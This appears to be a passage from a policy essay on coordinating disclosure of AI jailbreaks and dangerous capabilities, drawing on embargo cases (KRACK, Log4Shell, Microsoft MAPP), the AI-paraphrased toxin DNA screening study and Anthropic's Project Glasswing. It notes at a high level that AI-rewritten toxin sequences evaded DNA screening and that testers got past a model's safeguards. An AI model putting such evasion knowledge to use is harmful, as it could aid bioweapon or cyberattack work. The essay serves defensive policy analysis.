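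Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which guess matters than for producing an exact answer. A coordinator may do better to ask whether a developer's model has the ability yet than to argue about whether the developer leaks 15 or 20 per cent of the time.

### The least cautious finder

Careful recipients are no protection against other people who find the same capability. Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take a harmful step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, one person's misjudgment is enough to do the damage, even if all of them want only the common good. Until the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine the *Progressive* then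 worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was itself dangerous.

In their model, publication has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each finder estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, so when *V* is negative, each finder wrongly publishes with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* finders work independently, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for leaks.

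If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single finder makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four finders, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Anyone with an account can use a frontier model, so a jailbreak may easily have ten finders.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. A finder's choice to publish matters only if everyone else has held back, so the finder should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that all the others judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where the true value of publishing and the errors in the finders' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, two finders do best if each publishes only when their own estimate is above 0.54. With four finders, the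 threshold rises to 1.

AI finders would struggle to follow this advice because they seldom know how many others have found the same problem. They can't easily ask because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, sharing information may be the step in dispute. A coordinator that receives several reports of one jailbreak could tell each finder how many others have reported it and chosen to wait, without revealing anything about the method.

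The curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because one mistaken party can block it, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. If eight developers must all repair a shared weakness, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the repair isn't worth making, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will decline and the effort will fail.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this argument, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Software security also gives some reason for doubt. Vendors often repair flaws partly because they fear the finder will publish, and a custom of always waiting for the most cautious person would remove that pressure. The case for restraint is stronger for a dangerous capability, since publishing it does not lead to a repair.

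### An early repair, with permission

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, discovered a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected modern Wi-Fi networks, while rereading code from OpenBSD, a free operating system. Vanhoef recounts in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that around 14 July he wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested, and on 15 July he wrote to OpenBSD with a suggested fix. He planned to publish around the end of August.

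Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, objected that making a volunteer hold back a finished fix for a month was very discouraging. Vanhoef agreed to let OpenBSD release its fix without explaining it. Meanwhile, other vendors' replies had convinced him that the flaw was in the protocol itself, so he brought in CERT/CC, which notified a much larger group on 28 August. The embargo now ran until 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, which was the original deadline according to *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Fichtner, 2017). Anyone who studied the patch therefore had 47 days to work out the flaw before the public heard of it.

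Vanhoef came to see his permission as a bad decision, and said that OpenBSD would now hear of flaws closer to the end of an embargo. OpenBSD's developers disagreed. Stefan Sperling, quoted in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, argued that the extension would have left their users exposed to insiders who already knew of the flaw, and that nobody could identify them all.

The dates show that OpenBSD fixed the flaw early, with permission from Mathy Vanhoef, who had found it. Even isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that criticizes the project's habits, accepts that OpenBSD never technically broke an embargo. Vanhoef objected that somebody might have rediscovered the flaw from the patch. He did not report that anybody had, and he could not tell whether attackers were using the flaw.

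Notifying OpenBSD later was thus a precaution rather than a punishment for proven harm, and a mild one, because its users would still get a patch. Vanhoef was partly to blame for the original mistake, since he agreed terms with one vendor before he knew how many others the flaw affected. Someone who finds an AI jailbreak could make the same mistake by promising the first developer a date and then discovering that the jailbreak works on five more models.

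Developers can also release fixes early by accident. Ted Unangst, who worked on the encryption library LibreSSL, had advance copies of fixes from a related project, OpenSSL. In *regarding embargoes*, he writes that he saw OpenSSL had begun to publish the secret fixes in its own code, assumed the embargo was over, and released his too soon. A coordinator can prevent that kind of confusion by telling everyone explicitly when to publish.

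This risk is lower for hosted AI models because outsiders can't inspect a changed classifier. A developer of open-weight models is closer to OpenBSD's position. If it retrains a model to remove an ability and releases the result, anyone can compare the two versions and may be able to work out what it removed.

### China's reporting rule and Log4Shell

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, which usually means before a patch exists (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners include a known military contractor and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

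Lawyers and journalists describe the scope of the duty differently. Garrigues, a law firm, says it falls on the suppliers of network products. Linklaters, another law firm, notes that companies that only operate networks are encouraged but not required to tell the supplier about a flaw. It adds that the rules cover foreign-owned businesses in mainland China but do not seem to cover companies registered abroad. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty more broadly and say it seems to include flaws that researchers find in other companies' code.

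Log4Shell tested the rule within three months. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, sets out the dates. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that supports Log4j. Apache thought an embargo was impractical because so many programs used Log4j, and its volunteers worked on a fix in public from 29 November. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly obscured picture of an attack on the messaging service WeChat. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which rushed out its fix the next day.

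Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, according to the Chinese government, 19 days after it had told Apache. If it had reported within 48 hours, officials would have known of one of the most serious flaws in years about 13 days before the public did.

On 22 December, Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company and would reconsider after six months. Reuters relied on state-backed media, which cited a ministry notice. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, said the new law encouraged companies to tell the government first, although the industry's custom was to tell the vendor first. The American board found no public official explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer the board's question about a penalty.

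This case does not confirm the reasonable suspicion that China's reporting rule aids espionage. The board examined classified and public evidence and found no sign that Chinese or other state hackers had used Log4Shell before 9 December. The only earlier activity, on 1 and 2 December, looked like tests of the engineer's own example. The board thought BoundaryX might have worked out the flaw from a trial version of Apache's repair, but could not verify this. If it did, the flaw leaked through the visible repair, not through the reporting rule.

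The wider evidence is also only suggestive. In 2022, Microsoft found that China-based groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso cite this finding but acknowledge that less than a year of data does not establish a trend.

The better-supported worry is that the Alibaba engineer's case will deter other researchers from disclosing flaws. He followed accepted disclosure practice and, by most accounts, his employer suffered for it. CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j* quotes the board's chair, Rob Silvers, who feared that China's rules would discourage people from reporting flaws to software developers at all. A Chinese researcher who finds a jailbreak in both an American and a Chinese model may likewise decide not to tell either developer.

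It is uncertain whether the rule covers AI findings. A jailbreak might count as a vulnerability in a network product, although DeepSeek told CERT/CC in 2025 that a traditional jailbreak was not one. A dangerous capability is even less likely to count. But a government can ask its own companies about a capability directly, so a narrow reading of the rule gives a coordinator little assurance.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

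Microsoft has dealt with this problem for years. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks straight away. In its *MAPP Update* (2012), Microsoft announced that it had traced a leak of confidential data from the programme to a member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech.

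The suspected leak of 2025 is much less certain. In May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest run by the security company Trend Micro. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attacks began on 7 July, before most customers could have installed a patch. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs of Trend Micro inferred from the timing that someone in the programme had leaked the details.

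The coincidence is striking, but other people had known of the flaw since May, and attackers could have found it themselves. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated a possible leak, but not that it found one. Microsoft still restricted the programme in July for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Windows Central reports that about a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme and would now get a general written description instead of working attack code.

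Under its current rules, Microsoft gives members with a reporting duty general information six hours before a patch. Members without that duty can get technical guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record. A few trusted partners help test the guidance. Childs had earlier described the first notices going out two weeks before release.

Every applicant must sign an NDA, disclose any duty to report flaws to others, and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe. After each release, members report on the protections they built, and Microsoft may suspend or expel those that fall short. The six-hour limit, by contrast, depends on a country's law rather than the company's conduct. Microsoft can reasonably argue that no NDA overrides a legal duty to report, but the limit still treats an honest Chinese company the same as a dishonest one.

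### What a coordinator can hold back

A coordinator for AI findings could borrow most of these methods, starting with the order of notices. If a jailbreak works on nine hosted models, it could tell the eight careful developers first and the ninth after they have repaired their safeguards. By then a leak would expose only the ninth model, though that model would stay open to attack for longer. If attackers are likely to find the jailbreak themselves soon, a leak would do about as much harm as leaving the ninth model unrepaired, so the coordinator should tell the ninth developer whenever that developer is more likely to act than to leak. For example, it should tell a developer with a 50 per cent chance of acting and a 20 per cent chance of leaking.

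Staging disclosure works differently for a capability, because the other developers never reach a point where a leak stops mattering. The coordinator could have a trusted tester give each developer its score only once its model approached the dangerous level. Developers that were far behind would hear nothing, and those that were warned would learn little new about whether the capability was attainable. The tester would need access to unreleased models, which a careless developer may refuse.

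The coordinator can also choose what to send. A finder's report usually includes the method, but a developer may need only a way to block it. For a shared jailbreak, the coordinator could supply a ready-made filter or examples for training a classifier. The examples may reveal much of the method. A recipient could also probe the filter to learn what it blocks, but reconstructing the jailbreak that way takes more effort than reading it in a leaked email. For a capability, a set of questions with the answers removed would be safer than full transcripts, although a developer could still use the questions as a training target.

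A developer that is told later has less time to leak. If a developer has a 20 per cent chance of leaking over a six-week embargo, and the daily risk is constant, it has less than a 4 per cent chance of leaking in the final week. In the example of nine developers, telling the ninth a week before the end would add about 3 percentage points to the total risk instead of 17. The real reduction is probably smaller, because spies inside a company would pass on a notice the day it arrived.

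A week may also be too short to do anything useful. Fable 5 came back with its new classifier 19 days after the US government's order, though negotiations with officials took some of that time. Telling every developer late and on the same day would be fairer, but it would delay the careful ones and leave every model vulnerable in the meantime. This approach makes sense only when the repair is quick or when the coordinator has no good reason to trust one developer more than another.

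Limiting how developers may use the warning is another safeguard against one that might pursue the capability. The Frontier Model Forum already restricts its members to using shared information for safety and security, and a coordinator could ask other developers to accept the same terms. These terms would work better against leaks than against a developer pursuing the capability, because leaks eventually become visible, while outsiders may never see a change in research priorities.

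The threat of losing early notice gives recipients some reason to keep their promises, but the coordinator has to know who broke them. In the example of nine developers, the ninth is an obvious suspect after any leak, but the chance that it leaked is 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 63 per cent. A coordinator who always blamed it would be wrong more than a third of the time. Sending each developer a slightly different version of the notice would help trace a leak. Without evidence of that kind, giving the suspect shorter notice next time is easier to justify than expelling it.

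### Whether to leave a developer out

Exclusion can greatly reduce the risk of leaks. Leaving out the ninth developer, for example, more than halves the total risk. Exclusion also keeps a lagging company from getting a hint about what to build, and gives developers a reason to become more trustworthy. Some developers might refuse to share anything if a rival they distrust is on the list, so including that rival could result in fewer warnings overall.

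Excluding a company from advance warnings harms the people who use its products and others whom those products affect. In June 2014 OpenSSL gave most makers of operating systems a few days' warning of serious flaws but did not warn OpenBSD, whose users had to wait some hours longer for a patch after the flaws became public. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, had declined a place on a mailing list for such warnings the month before, so the omission was not simply OpenSSL's fault, but OpenBSD's users had no say in either decision.

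An excluded developer also hasn't promised to keep the flaw secret. In 2018 OpenBSD was outside the embargo on a flaw in Intel processors known as Lazy FPU. De Raadt discussed the flaw in a conference talk, and Colin Percival, a former security officer of the rival system FreeBSD, wrote a working attack within a couple of hours, which made the embargo pointless. OpenBSD's developers maintained that they had discovered the flaw independently, while Percival thought somebody had leaked it to de Raadt, but in either case excluding OpenBSD had not kept the flaw secret.

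Exclusion tends to favour established companies, because they have the contacts, security teams and record of past cases that make a developer look safe. A new company cannot build a record if nobody warns it. When existing members help decide who may join, they can keep out a competitor and give caution as the reason. A finder who relied on the Forum today would exclude every developer but its six members by default. Microsoft partly avoids this problem by letting new partners start with short notice and earn longer notice.

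Foreign companies are particularly likely to be left out, because a coordinator in the United States can easily assume that a Chinese company is likely to pass the warning on. But the Chinese rule also seems to cover an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai. It is better to ask whether the company has a duty to report, as Microsoft asks applicants, and a coordinator should ask American and European developers too.

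The case for leaving a developer out is weak when a jailbreak already works on its public model. Attackers may find the jailbreak anyway, and notifying the developer late, with a filter to block it, would carry fairly little risk. The case for withholding details is much stronger when the developer's model does not yet have the capability, because the developer has nothing to restrict and could benefit from the details. Developers of open-weight models fall in between. A notice cannot help with copies that people have already downloaded, but if it arrives before the next release, it could still persuade the developer to hold that release back.

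## Warning those who can block the harm outside the models

Many attacks depend on a step that no AI developer controls. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and the maintainer of a program can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. These defences work whichever model an attacker has used, so a finder can warn the defenders before deciding which developers to trust.

In the earlier example of three equally capable models, a checkpoint that stopped half of otherwise successful attacks would cut the success rate from 20 per cent to 10 without any developer's help. It would also halve the 5 per cent success rate of attackers who used no AI, and it would work just as well if one of the models were open-weight.

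Defenders can also work with less dangerous information than developers need. The biology laboratory in the earlier example would have to give developers its 40 questions so that they could test their models. A DNA seller needs to know what a well-advised novice might order, but not how to get the advice out of a model. Such a notice is still dangerous because it could show an attacker what to order, but it gives a lagging developer no test to train against. O'Brien and colleagues' plan would pass reports to defenders through a government coordinator. In two real cases, the finders contacted defenders directly.

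### The DNA screening study

A laboratory that wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it. Sellers use software to check each order for resemblances to the genes of known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools weaken this check because they can propose a new sequence that should fold into the same shape as a known toxin. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so the new protein may act like the toxin even though its sequence looks quite different. A biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, as Tessa Alexanian of the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) explains in a Microsoft Research podcast, so the order is still a good place to intervene.

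In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to produce thousands of rewritten versions of the toxin ricin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that they took the results to the heads of two leading DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose screening missed them. Up to 100 per cent escaped detection, according to Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*.

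Because the design tools were already public and nobody could recall them, Horvitz and Wittmann treated the screening software as the product that needed a patch. They consulted Microsoft's security chiefs and set up a confidential team like those that respond to software flaws. The eventual study had twelve authors from eight organisations, including IBBIS, makers of screening software and both DNA suppliers. The team reasoned that it might as well tell anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy would achieve little against such a person.

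Jake Beal, who worked on the screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, discovered why it had failed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that the software looked for long stretches of DNA that matched known toxins, and the rewriting had broken these up. The design tools had preserved the parts most important to the protein's structure, so the software could look for those instead. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

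A patch that recognised rewritten ricin might still have missed other rewritten proteins, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that they used three open-source models to generate 76,080 variants. They predicted each variant's shape by computer, then scored how closely it matched the original and how reliable the prediction seemed. The variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, and so the most important to catch. Four developers of screening software ran the sequences through their tools.

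Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the unpatched tools flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their original form. They did much worse on the variants, and in some cases caught hardly any of those most likely to work. After the patches, the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of that group, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The 3 per cent they missed is a share of the variants most likely to work, not of all 76,080.

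Around July 2024, with the patches ready, the team notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. The team released a preliminary paper that December and published the full study in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The patches had taken weeks to develop, but Wittmann estimates that deciding what to publish took one and a half to two years.

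### Publishing the study without the recipe

Some of the experts the team consulted argued that nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were too grave to share anything. A White House biosecurity official had already told Horvitz in 2023 that he probably shouldn't distribute the first paper. *Science* then rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

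Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS controls access to the sensitive material, which it holds in three tiers: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences marked to show which ones the software caught, and the code that produced them. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian adds that rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and if IBBIS closes, it must hand the material to another trusted organisation.

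This is a good approach to copy for a capability that several AI models share, because it lets outsiders check the evidence without giving everyone the test questions. Its protection is more limited than it seems, however, because the design tools are still public and an attacker with enough skill could use them to rebuild the sequences. Alexanian presents the restrictions as a way to avoid making that easier.

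The size of the original danger is also uncertain. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the tools may not yet be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it enough to evade the patched software. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig, quoted in heise online's *Study*, criticised the reliance on computer predictions, and Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objected that scientists had already been working on the problem for two or three years. These are fair reasons to find the result less alarming, but they don't count against the patch, which cost little and closed most of the gap.

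### Why the screening companies cooperated

The case was close to an ordinary software disclosure because a few programs did the screening and their makers could change them quickly. DNA companies compete hard, but none of them wants to sell a toxin to someone who would kill with it, and they had been working together on screening since 2010. Nobody had to delay a product or admit that a rival was ahead. The team also didn't need the cooperation of the design tools' developers, who could have done little about copies already in use.

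The team could also risk keeping quiet for nine months because there were so few attackers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Michigan Public, 2025). In software, attackers would have constantly tried to rediscover a vulnerability kept secret for that long.

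Screening still has large gaps that a patch can't close. It has been largely voluntary in the United States, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes growing political support for stronger rules. AIChE notes that some companies sell benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, where no seller reviews the order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of these companies belonged to the consortium, which replied that they had screened correctly and had known that the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT. This is a reasonable defence of the twelve companies, but it is less convincing as a defence of the system because it shows how heavily screening depends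 on the customer's name.

The patch will also become outdated. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the software could recognise rewritten genes from short fragments. Without further changes, two of the four tools did so reliably with fragments as short as 50 units of DNA. Of the others, one missed too many hazards and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both improved. All four would fail against working proteins that bore almost no resemblance to natural ones. Current design tools seem largely unable to produce such proteins, but no deployable software yet exists that would catch them by predicting what they do. Diggans would like to repeat the whole exercise every six months. That schedule would also suit a coordinator of AI findings, because each new generation of models could reopen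 cases that had seemed closed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders the dangerous model itself, rather than test cases as in the DNA study. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview as able to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and wanted the owners of important software to find the flaws in it first.

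Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The launch partners included two rival AI developers, Google and Microsoft, which also make software that needs protecting, but not OpenAI.

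Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the written details. The code doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can check that they match it. A finder could also publish a hash to prove when it discovered an AI capability without describing the evidence.

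Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. People checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. More than a third of the checked reports were therefore false or overstated. That is a good rate for a flaw-finder, but it creates a lot of extra work for volunteers who receive the reports unchecked.

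Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had patched 75, or 14 per cent, of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share was bound to be low so early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, and Anthropic thinks it missed some repairs, but it also acknowledges a shortage of people to do the work. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. Companies that were fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Defenders could therefore get much of the benefit without secret access to a better model.

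### How long the head start lasted

On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten runs, and Mythos in three of ten. A difference of one run is very weak evidence about which model is better. The simulated network had no active defences, so neither result shows that the models could beat an alert security team. But GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, as Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) points out, and AISI's testers had got past its safeguards.

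Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and still expected that many other companies would need 6 to 12 months to reach the level of Mythos. That estimate may have been right for most of them, but defenders lose their lead when the first capable rival model goes on sale.

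Anthropic's public announcement seems to have done little harm. It probably didn't cause OpenAI to catch up. Three weeks is too short to train a frontier model, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly emerge from general progress in programming and autonomy. A competitor following that progress would have learned little from hearing that Mythos could hack. Thousands of organisations outside the programme learned from the announcement that they needed to hurry, and Anthropic says that many began to check their code with public models.

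Even a short lead had some value, because an attacker who had just gained the capability would have looked first at the partners' most important software. But the lead was 23 days, about a quarter of the normal disclosure period. If a coordinator waits for a finding before listing the defenders to warn, paperwork will take up much of the lead.

### Who should choose the defenders

Anthropic chose the partners itself. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the telecommunications company Comcast object to that kind of arrangement in a paper published by Aspen Digital, though they don't name Glasswing. They see early access to a powerful cyber model as a public matter, much like the disclosure of a flaw, and want common rules for what they call "Responsible Advanced Access".

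Their strongest argument is that no AI company knows all the equipment that runs power grids, telephone networks and banks, so it will overlook some of the organisations that most need help. Anthropic's expansion supports this, since it added power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group had largely lacked. Garg and colleagues also worry that a chosen company gains an advantage over its competitors, and that those left out can't tell whether the reason was risk or personal connections. They add that releasing abilities faster than defenders can absorb them may slow the defence, which is roughly what the overloaded maintainers told Anthropic.

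They propose a public framework that would settle who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they gain access, who coordinates them, and what happens to those who break the rules. They leave open who should be the convener, but suggest American bodies that already bring companies and officials together.

Companies like Comcast would benefit from such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run the work in the long term. The dispute with the White House over which organisations could use Mythos also showed how awkward it is for a company to choose them once a government has its own list. The best objection is that a public consultation in April would have taken longer than Anthropic's lead lasted. That is a reason to agree the rules before the next such model appears. In October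 2026 Anthropic moved some way towards such rules by opening three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, although it still judges the applications.

### Telling defenders what to do but not why

The cryptography warning of December 2026 gave defenders less information than either project did. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch quickly to newer encryption, but did not tell the public what was wrong with the old encryption.

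Officials could do this because the replacement already existed. An operator can install new encryption without knowing how the old kind fails, just as an administrator in 2008 could install the DNS patch without knowing Kaminsky's attack. The disadvantage was also the same. Operators didn't know which algorithms were affected, so they couldn't decide which systems to change first or how much disruption the change was worth. An instruction without reasons works best when defenders would take the step anyway and only need to take it sooner.

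### Harms without a checkpoint

Some findings have no obvious outside defender to warn. A few years before the DNA study, another team asked an AI tool to propose molecules with the properties of nerve agents, and it produced 40,000 in under six hours. The researchers published a warning, withheld the structures and made none of the molecules, but no software maker had a product to patch. David Relman of Stanford told NPR he thought the DNA study also left people wondering what they were supposed to do. Convincing frauds written by a model are even harder to block from outside, because anyone with a telephone could be a target. For such harms, the coordinator has to rely on the developers, despite the difficulty of reaching and trusting them.

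Warning more defenders also makes a leak more likely. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos, which was meant only for chosen defenders, on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), so the weak point was a supplier rather than one of the defenders. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but a criminal group with the same access might have. Anthropic learned of the breach late, and the forum members had been using the model for two weeks when the press reported it.

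The DNA team avoided this by first telling only the few people who could write the patch, then telling the wider industry when it was ready. Similarly, the biology laboratory could ask the makers of screening software to look for the orders that its finding made more likely, without sending them the models' answers, and tell DNA sellers once the update was available. If the update took two weeks, the developers of the six models would hear about the finding two weeks later, and their safeguards would stay unchanged in the meantime. That delay is worth accepting when one of the models is open-weight or one of the developers is likely to leak. When all six models are hosted and their developers are reliable, the laboratory has little reason to delay and should tell both groups on the same day.
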